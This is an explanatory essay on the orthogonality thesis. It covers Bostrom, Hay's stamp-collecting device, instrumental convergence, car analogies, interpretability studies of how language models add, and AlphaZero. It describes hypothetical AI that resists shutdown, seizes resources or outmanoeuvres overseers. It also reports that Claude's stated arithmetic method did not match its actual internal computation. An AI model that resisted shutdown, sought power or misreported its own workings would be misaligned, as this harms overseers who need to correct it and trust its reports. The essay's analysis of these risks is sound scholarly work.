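# Why a highly intelligent agent need not want what its creators consider sensible

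## The objection that a clever machine would not want something stupid

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), holds roughly that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. A very capable machine could just as well aim to make paperclips as to cure malaria. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known statement in 2012, and people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic usually rely on it. Many people object that a machine able to outwit all of humanity would surely notice that making paperclips is not worthwhile.

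Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety to a general audience, described a machine that collects stamps so well that it becomes deadly. He did so in an episode of the YouTube series *Computerphile*, which TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020) dates to 17 June 2015. Viewers replied that the machine was stupid, because a device that chases one simple goal and cannot choose a better one is not highly intelligent. Others argued that ethical reasoning takes intelligence, so a machine cleverer than people should be better at it than they are, and if it concluded that humanity ought to die, then perhaps humanity ought to. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, met the same instinct among philosophers. In the draft of *General purpose intelligence* he sums it up as the belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything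 will be fine", and asks those who hold it to argue for it instead of treating it as the default.

Nick Hay, a computer scientist, answered the objection by describing step by step how a stamp-collecting device would work. In the design quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, the device runs for one year, sending and receiving packets, the small units of data that computers exchange, over the internet. It has a model of the universe that can predict which packets will arrive and what the outgoing ones will do. For every possible sequence of packets, the device uses the model to predict how the world would end up and counts the stamps. It then sends the sequence with the highest count, which may well mean infecting the internet. Hay anticipates the protest that the device would realise the human collector had nothing like this in mind, or would ask whether there is something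 better to do than collect stamps. He replies that the design is given in full, and none of its steps has the device question itself or doubt what it is doing.

Nobody could build Hay's machine, because no computer could run through every sequence of packets and simulate the universe for each. A critic may fairly say that any machine people can build will have to think in some other way, and that this might lead it to doubt its goal. But the critic then has to say which part of the machine's intelligence would produce that doubt.

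### Stupid means and stupid ends

Miles's reply to his viewers begins with how people use the word "stupid". Going out into the snow without a coat is stupid if one does it believing the day is warm, but sensible if one has just come out of a sauna and wants to cool down. Hunting for a pogo stick is a stupid way to begin a journey to a distant town, but a reasonable thing to do for fun. In these cases, one can check the belief against the evidence and the action against the goal.

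The pogo stick is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Leonard Dung illustrates the difference with money, which people want for what it buys (*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*). Because a final goal serves no further goal against which it could be judged, Miles concludes that final goals cannot be stupid at all.

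A final goal can be criticized, but only by a standard from outside the agent's own aims, and then it matters whose standard it is. In everyday talk, people don't say whose standard they mean because they are talking about other people, who mostly want similar things. They use "stupid" to mean "stupid given what people normally want". A machine whose final goal is to collect stamps doesn't want those things, and by its standard human life would count as stupid because it produces so few stamps. Moral realists, who think that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, will object that the standard for judging goals is not merely a human one. They may be right, but they would still have to show that a machine that fell short of that standard would be worse at planning.

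Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether being rational requires having sensible goals. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), gives the example of a person whose main desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher may call this person irrational, but an economist typically will not if the person's preferences are consistent and the person acts on them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopts the economists' view for the purpose of his argument and adds a requirement of skill. By intelligence he means roughly the ability to predict, plan, and fit means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so will always accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Bostrom leaves open whether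 this man is irrational, because the man could be a superb planner either way.

Intelligence, in this instrumental sense, is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means that reach a given goal across many situations. A program that plays one game perfectly but can do nothing else therefore has very little of it. A superintelligence is a system with an extreme degree of this skill, far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks.

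Some viewers told Miles that this wins the argument by definition. He answered that they could use the word "intelligent" however they liked, but a machine that outmanoeuvres everyone who tries to switch it off is just as dangerous if it doesn't qualify as intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), makes the same reply.

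Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give a better version of the objection. They accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but argue that to threaten humanity, a machine would need to do more than optimise well within a fixed task. A chess program models only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and recognise, for instance, that it cannot win once somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also think that some things are more important than winning.

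Any planner trying to win can use the thought that it might be switched off, because that danger affects how to win, but the thought that other things matter more does not help it win. A system might well be capable of having that second thought without anything in it that makes the thought a reason to stop. Müller and Cannon are right that this needs an argument, and that the definition of intelligence does not provide one.

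### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom's wording is careful. He writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, and the picture he has in mind is a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. (He defends the thesis partly by arguing that it does not depend on any one theory of how beliefs motivate action, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues more formally for a narrower version.)

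The "more or less" covers some exceptions that Bostrom himself lists. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is properly connected to its decision-making, and this too may take some processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon argues that these exceptions make the thesis false, strictly speaking, because enormous numbers of goals are too complex for enormous numbers of minds, and enormous numbers of others undermine themselves. Bostrom's paper described the constraints as "weak", and Cannon noticed that the word was missing when the passage reappeared in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His argument seems correct against the claim that any mind can have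 any goal, but it does not support Miles's viewers. The exceptions rule out goals that are too complex or self-defeating, and a pointless goal need not be either. Counting stamps takes less memory than caring about human welfare does, and wanting more stamps does not make a machine less intelligent. Cannon also grants that final goals could vary far more than people would expect from their experience of one another.

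Even a pointless, harmless-looking goal can be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to favour the same intermediate ones. Staying in operation and gaining resources, for example, help with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi can always use more computers, and the people who own the world's matter and energy, or who might interfere, are obstacles to that goal.

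Even a modest target may not be safe. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cares about.

How much one can predict from this is disputed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) built a mathematical model of an agent that has randomly chosen preferences over outcomes and always picks the option with the best expected result by those preferences. He found some truth in the idea that such agents tend to seek power. He also proved that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing its final goals, and in those cases the tendency predicts nothing. Tarsney argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute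 power.

### Three claims of different strength

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different versions of it in mind. The weakest is the possibility claim, that highly intelligent agents with goals humans find senseless can exist. A single sound design would prove it, whereas disproving it would take an argument that rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of. Hay's machine goes some way towards a proof, but it requires unlimited computing power.

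The no-extra-difficulty claim is stronger. It holds that an agent can pursue a strange goal for its own sake almost as easily as for pay. Arbital illustrates this with aliens who credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. According to the claim, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well, without any distortion in its reasoning. The claim would be false if the unpaid agent needed a blind spot to keep it from seeing how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot made it worse at everything else. Settling the question would require comparing agents that differ only in their final goals, or finding efficient designs that work equally well with any goal.

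Evidence of that sort is thin. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects to readers who had given the thesis a 99 per cent probability. The only robust argument he sees concerns agents with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address efficiency. He can imagine, for example, that large minds must work constantly to stop some of their internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, and that a mind with very simple values could avoid this work. His doubts give no reason to expect clever machines to be kind, because if some goals do carry a penalty, he expects human values to suffer from it sooner than paperclips. He does not expect the penalty to be ruinous. In a toy model of two rival projects whose productivity varies widely by chance, a project with a 5 per cent handicap still comes out ahead about 48 per cent of the time.

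The likelihood claim is that the ways AI is actually built will probably produce goals its creators would reject. Nothing said so far implies this. The thesis allows for benevolent machines as well as stamp-collecting ones, and Bostrom notes that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Tarsney treats the difficulty of getting the goals right as a separate premise, and is unsure whether it is true. The evidence has to come from real training methods: what they produce, how often that differs from what the developers wanted, and whether the differences shrink or grow as systems become more capable.

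Much of the resistance to the thesis rests on this objection. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the thesis's "practical version" because, he argues, anyone who accepts it must give up on education as a means of moral improvement. His argument concerns what learning tends to do, so it could be right even if a brilliant agent that wants only to collect stamps is possible.

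*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more developed objection. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. In living things, it argues, the two evolved together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a plausible account of evolution, and it gives a reason to expect that an intelligent system will have some values. It gives rather less reason to expect that an artificial system's makers will approve of its values.

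A commenter on Arbital suspects defenders of proving a claim that is true but useless, then relying on a different one that is useful but implausible. The warning is fair, because even a good argument that such a machine is possible is no evidence that anyone is about to build one.

### Wrong goal, wrong reading, no interest

A machine may do something its creators find senseless for at least three reasons. One is that they gave it the wrong goal. Hay's collector presumably wanted a nicer collection and a world to enjoy it in, but the device's goal is only to collect more stamps. Greater intelligence does not help here, and generally makes the result worse, because the machine gets better at doing what its creators mistakenly asked for.

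Or the machine may have the right goal and misunderstand it. For example, a device built to do whatever the collector would approve of might somehow come to believe that he would approve of infecting the internet. That belief is false, and intelligence helps correct false beliefs. Miles's viewers have a point in this case, because a more intelligent machine would very likely see its mistake and, given its goal, change its behavior.

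The remaining possibility is that the machine understands what its creators want and is not moved by it. This can also be true of a machine with the wrong goal. Hay's device has a model of the whole universe, including the collector, so the model contains information about what he would have wanted, but the device uses it only to forecast stamps. What the collector wants is a fact about him, and an agent can know it without wanting the same thing. A good swindler knows what his victim wants better than the victim's friends do, and uses that knowledge to cheat him. Some philosophers accept motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it, but that view is about moral judgments, and working out what someone wants does not require one.

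## The car and the runner: what outperforming humans does and does not show

It is hard to imagine a machine that knows what people want without wanting it too, because the only very clever beings anyone has met are people. To make this easier, defenders of the orthogonality thesis often compare the machine to a car, which goes faster than any human runner without legs. In this comparison, speed stands for capability, the runner's legs and gait for the human way of thinking, and the car's destination for the goal.

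People draw two conclusions from the fact that a car can outrun a person, and one can accept either without the other. The first is that a machine might outperform people at mental work without thinking as they do, since a car wins without running as they do. The second is that perhaps nobody can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, just as a bystander can't infer a car's destination from its speed. A machine that thinks very differently from people could still have a goal they like. And a machine that copied human thought in every detail might still want something awful, since people with very different aims can run in the same way.

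The idea that machines can outperform people by using different methods is old. At a lecture on 26 September 1985, someone asked the physicist Richard Feynman whether a machine would ever think like human beings and be more intelligent than they are. *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence* (Veisdal, 2019) gives a transcript of his answer. Feynman said that an engineer who wants a machine to move fast over the ground could try to copy a cheetah's running, but that it is easier to use wheels, and that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He expected the same of thinking. Machines would do arithmetic differently from people and do it better, and making them do it in a more human way "would be going backwards". He didn't mention a human runner or discuss where the fast machine is heading. The version that includes a destination is now a common comparison with no particular author.

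### Three uses of the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compare an AI to a driver. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a person can drive very well and still have no wish to go anywhere you care about. Their example is an AI that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. They mean that this AI competently steers the world towards an outcome people wouldn't choose, though many readers think they are calling it stupid for failing to notice how good happiness is.

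In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander used a car to make nearly the opposite point. In Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, he treated the match between a sports car and a cheetah as a coincidence, because the two reach the same speed by unrelated means. He wondered whether neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units, were different. They had begun to equal the parts of the brain that recognise faces and speech, and he thought they might be doing the same thing for the same reasons. If so, people might be closer than they think to understanding human motivation as well as human intelligence. Alexander called all this uninformed speculation, but it suggests a sensible condition on the comparison, which is that it works only where the machine gets its results by other means.

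Others find the comparison with cars reassuring. In 2016, a reader called SelfAwarePatterns commented on *It's not Intelligence*, a Conscious Entities blog post about a talk by the writer Sam Harris on the dangers of AI. The reader pointed out that cars outrun people, planes fly, and heavy machinery moves loads that no labourer could shift. The reader thought AI would probably surpass people too, but doubted that it would cast them aside, and suggested that the future might consist of everyone playing games while robots do the drudgery.

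Cars displaced horses but not people, because people were driving them. The comparison is reassuring because it assumes that people will control AI too. The reader expresses this assumption in saying that machines won't be motivated to take over unless somebody gives them that motive. Another commenter replied that people may give an AI a harmless goal and the AI may then choose its own sub-goals, which is the worry about instrumental convergence.

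The post has a better argument for staying calm. It holds that a machine can have computation, inventiveness or agency (desires, plans and intentions) without having the others. If machines with no desires can supply great speed or originality, people can use them against any AI that does have desires, and that AI has no natural advantage. In the comparison, people would have fast cars too. This assumes that machines without agency are as good at the relevant work as machines with it. One commenter doubted that companies would settle for machines without agency, since an AI that does engineering design is worth more if it can think outside the existing product line.

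### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are an odd case for Feynman's prediction about arithmetic. Engineers design the procedure a pocket calculator uses to add, but nobody gives one to a language model, which is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out how it adds.

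In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for part of a language model. The substitute has 30 million components, called features, which often respond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

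They found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One is approximate, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. When they traced the answer within this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the school method. In its plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn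 to do them without such hints.

Another experiment suggests that the model uses the last-digit feature to add. The same feature is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

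Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even in those the method captures only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The model's way of adding also resembles human arithmetic in some ways. It has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have, and a person in a hurry might well estimate the total and then fix the last digit.

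Still, the example supports the conclusion about method. It also shows that a system can describe its own workings in human terms and be wrong. Someone who had only the model's explanation would have concluded that it adds as people do. The example has no bearing on goals, because the schoolchild and the model are both trying to get 95.

### Who picks the destination?

An ordinary car goes where its driver chooses, and the driver is a person with human wants. An intelligent agent has no separate driver, so comparing it to a car leaves out the question that critics of the orthogonality thesis care about, which is whether working out which goals to pursue is part of being intelligent.

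*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes a podcast debate between Russell, an AI researcher, and Mitchell, a computer scientist. She argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that burned all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have. That is a good reason to expect fewer misread instructions, but a machine can understand an instruction correctly and still have some other goal.

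Yudkowsky and Soares partly fix the comparison by including the driver. Skilled drivers go to all sorts of places, and advanced driving lessons don't change where people want to spend their holidays. But driving is a narrow skill, so a critic can accept that it doesn't determine where people want to go and still maintain that intelligence, which is much broader, constrains what an agent wants.

To answer that critic, Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument that doesn't involve cars. Their argument in *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is the no-extra-difficulty claim again, illustrated by a person who sells titanium cubes to feed a family. The car comparison won't persuade anyone who already doubts that claim.

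### Is intelligence one thing?

Speed is a single quantity, so anyone with a stopwatch can rank a car, a cheetah and a sprinter. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that intelligence is not a single quantity. He writes that people picture it like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses further up and superintelligence off the chart. But nobody can correctly rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

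He also compares artificial minds to physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything a person does. He expects the same of artificial minds because engineers always face trade-offs, and a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

Russell agrees with Kelly that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine is quite meaningless. But he replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a machine could exceed human abilities on every dimension that matters. It would then be smarter than humans, however many dimensions there are.

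That reply shows that the phrase has a meaning, but not that anybody will build such a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that is unlikely. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to the instrumental sense. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One scoring scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as reasonable, a very different score. They call AI a "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses form patterns not seen in humans, with superhuman performance alongside mistakes that few people would make. They expect this to continue, and think such an uneven system is much more likely than one that surpasses people at virtually everything.

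Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, questioning whether humans are general enough to serve as the standard.

Alexander defends the ordinary word "intelligence" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He notes that people's verbal and mathematical test scores have a correlation of 0.72, and the grip strengths of their two hands have a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. "Strength" is still a meaningful word even though some people have a weak left hand. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can answer that a correlation found in one species need not hold for machines. But Alexander also points out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 does better than its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both kinds of test, so the abilities rose together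 in at least that family of machines. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar point about development. A growing child at some point becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, though it may be impossible to name the day.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single number captures intelligence, but the word can still be informative. A commenter on the forum post *The Futility of Intelligence* observes that "the cheetah won because it is fast" rules out other explanations, such as a head start or lazy competitors. A car's speed advantage also depends on the environment, since a car beats a runner on a road but loses to one on a staircase.

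If intelligence has many dimensions, Bostrom's graph needs more than one axis for it. The orthogonality thesis can easily be restated as the claim that more or less any mixture of abilities could go with more or less any goal. Having many dimensions is a bigger problem for the hope of Miles's viewers that a cleverer machine would be better at ethics, because that hope requires the abilities to rise together. If abilities can vary as independently as Kelly thinks, a machine could be an excellent planner with poor moral judgement.

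Uneven abilities affect how dangerous such a machine would be, because people might exploit its weaknesses to stop it. How much that helps depends on what the weaknesses are. If the machine plans and persuades better than any human, being bad at a physical task like folding laundry doesn't make it much safer.

### Cars do not learn from runners

When people apply the car comparison to present-day AI, its most serious weakness is probably that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas cars did not become fast by learning from runners. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, evidently got its explanation of the sum from people, even if it worked out the sum in a way it had not learned from them.

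*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found human influence in how another model calculates. It examined how Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve. It uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and for days of the week, including a set of 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one layer.

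*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's company post about the study, explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles at once. Each position is a remainder. On circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 17 sits at 1, 2, 7 and 17. To add 6 and 8, the model adds their positions on each circle. On the circle of 2, 0 and 0 make 0; on the circle of 5, 1 and 3 make 4; on the circle of 10, 6 and 8 make 14, which leaves 4. Together the resulting positions represent 14. Goodfire's researchers could change the month the model named by shifting these positions, but they had to push them to many times their natural size. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

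Few people would recognise this as the way they add. Yet the circles have sizes of 2, 5 and 10, which suit the decimal notation people use, and there is no obvious reason why a machine never trained on human writing would favour tens. The machine adds differently from people, as a car moves differently from a runner, but part of its method seems to reflect how people write numbers.

Yudkowsky and Soares favor the driver picture but warn against relying on either one. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say it is as much a mistake to assume that an AI works like a human as to assume that it works like a stereotypical machine. One has to look at how people make it and how it behaves.

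If a model can pick up base ten from human writing, perhaps it can pick up human values too. Alexander suggested in 2016 that a network good at forming categories from examples might acquire a moral sense the way a child does. A child learns the word "bird" when a parent points at a sparrow and later at a raven, and learns "bad" in much the same way, from being told off for hitting someone. He also noted that similar brain tissue handles perceiving, thinking and wanting, and that neither anatomy nor evolution suggests a deep separation between them.

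A car illustrates what it would mean for capability and goals to vary independently, but it can't prove that they do so in minds, because engineers designed its engine and steering as separate parts. If a mind's abilities and wants develop together, out of the same material and through the same training, then we might be able to infer something about a real system's goals from how capable it is, even though we can't infer a car's destination from its speed. This would matter a great deal for the likelihood claim, but it wouldn't affect the possibility claim, because there might be other ways of building minds.

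## Chess, Go and beetles: the limits of projecting one's own reasoning

People guess one another's aims all day and are mostly right. They do it by projection, which means asking what they would think or want in the other person's place. Someone who sees a stranger patting his pockets at a locked front door infers that he has lost his keys and wants to get in. The observer imagines standing at the door with empty pockets, notices what comes to mind, and assumes the stranger is thinking much the same thing.

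This works because human brains share a design, so one brain can serve as a working model of another. People also allow for differences, which is how a man who hates opera can still buy opera tickets for his wife. But he can allow only for the differences he knows about, and he bases the rest of his prediction on himself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that people have little choice but to predict each other this way, since nobody can work out what each neuron in another person's brain will do.

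Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger of projecting one's own reasoning with the covers of old pulp magazines, on which bug-eyed monsters carry off beautiful women. An insect-like alien has no evident reason to find a woman attractive. They guess that the illustrators never asked why it would, because they still found the woman attractive when they imagined being the monster.

The illustrators were wrong about what the monster would want, but people can also be wrong about how another mind will pursue its goals. Board games are good examples because everyone knows what the players want.

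### Predicting the result but not the moves

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better chess than its programmers did, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Yet the programmers knew it would try to win, and an ordinary player could be sure of losing to it.

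Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge never wrote his story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Arbital uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to explain how someone can be unsure of every move a chess player will make but sure of the result. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. In any single position, then, you have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

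If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad one, and you can expect to win sooner. But if Deep Blue makes the same move, it has rated that move above the one you thought best, so it has probably found something you missed. Your list of probabilities leaves out this difference because it doesn't include why Deep Blue chooses its moves.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its calculations by hand. In principle they could, but they would be running Deep Blue, very slowly, and could also use the results to play as well as it does. The argument does fail for games like noughts and crosses, which are so simple that people already know the best play and nobody plays at a superhuman level.

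Confidence about the result depends on knowing the goal and having evidence of the skill, and it may not extend beyond the game. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. When an agent's goal is unknown, one can sometimes infer it from the agent's behaviour. Arbital suggests that if its past actions have all led to the same sort of result, that result may be the goal, and one can expect more of it. But this requires a record of past behaviour, and people are most tempted to project their own reasoning onto an agent when they don't have one.

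### Move 37 and four grandmasters

In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match. Its move 37 in the second game, which it also won, surprised both Lee and the commentators. They knew AlphaGo was trying to win and understood Go very well, but their own sense of the game had not prepared them for that move.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat move 37 as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked. They used chess to test whether people can learn such knowledge. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search through possible continuations.

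The researchers began by looking for concepts inside the network. By a concept they meant a unit of useful knowledge, which they represented as a direction in the network's internal activity. They took a position and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with one it had considered and judged worse. At each step, the network's activity is a list of numbers, which we can call z⁺ for the better line and z⁻ for the worse one. The researchers looked for another list, v, for which the product v·z⁺ is higher than v·z⁻ at every step. Many lists would do, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero and leave out whatever is irrelevant. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.)

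The researchers discarded most of the concepts they found this way. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept only those that AlphaZero's games reconstructed better. This second test removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first.

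Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first attempted a set of puzzles as a baseline, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions but no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
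|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The totals are 13 of 52 before and 24 of 51 after. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. This left White better because the pawn advance had exposed Black's king, and without that advance the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The player who studied this concept improved from zero correct answers out of four to two, and described an idea from another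 of its puzzles as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players can hardly support more than that. The later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, although people at this level do that anyway. All four had the lessons, so there is no untaught champion to compare them with. Still, people can probably learn some of this alien reasoning, at least if they are among the best in the world and the material has passed a test for being teachable. Even after the lessons, the players disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles.

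AlphaZero also resembles human players in some ways. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the network represents, though nobody had given it any of them. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that the value of the pieces appeared first, then a burst of basic opening knowledge, then a long refinement of the openings. The overlap probably arises because people and AlphaZero face the same board and rules, which make some ideas useful to both. So projecting our own reasoning can help us predict the means even a very different mind will use, to the extent that the task dictates them. But AlphaZero's goal of winning comes from its designers, not from the task.

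### Foxes, rabbits and flour beetles

The best-known example of people projecting their own preferences comes from evolutionary biology. Yudkowsky writes in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Read the Sequences) that before 1966, a number of serious biologists believed predators limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. The most famous was V. C. Wynne-Edwards. According to Tooby's *On The False Allure of Group Selection* (2023), he thought selection between groups had widely produced adaptations that make individuals sacrifice their own reproduction to keep the group within what its environment can support. On this view, groups that overbred would eat all their food and die out, and restrained groups would take over the empty territory.

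This could happen, but it is difficult. Yudkowsky uses foxes and rabbits as his illustration. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare don't go only to other restrained foxes. The unrestrained foxes eat them too, and raise more cubs on them. Restraint can spread only if

C/B < F_ST,

where C is what restraint costs the animal that practises it, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. If restraint costs a fox one cub and is worth four to its neighbours, their relatedness has to be above a quarter.

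Yudkowsky also describes a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3 per cent and wholly altruistic groups do twice as well as wholly selfish ones. Migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals coexist. If either the group size or the altruist's loss of fitness is doubled, selfishness takes over completely. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists similar favourable conditions, including small groups, close relatives and little migration. It notes that most biologists think the combination is too rare to matter much in nature, though the debate continues.

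Researchers can create conditions in a laboratory that are rare in nature. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) kept populations of red flour beetles and selected among them every 37 days, favouring populations with many adults in some lines and few in others. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that, after nine rounds, there was an average of 178 beetles in the lines selected for large groups and 20 in the lines selected for small ones.

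Selection for small groups had therefore worked, and cannibalism had risen. Adults were eating eggs and larvae, and Yudkowsky says they especially ate female larvae. Anyone who shared Wynne-Edwards's outlook might instead have expected the 20 beetles to breed with restraint. In the lines selected for large groups, cannibalism had fallen.

Yudkowsky argues that the biologists started with the outcome they liked, a population in harmony with its food supply, and then looked for a reason why nature would produce it. People tend to consider first the solutions they would be happy to see, and stop once they have a persuasive argument for one. Asked how to keep a population small, they think of birth control and stop before they consider eating other parents' daughters, without noticing that they have stopped early.

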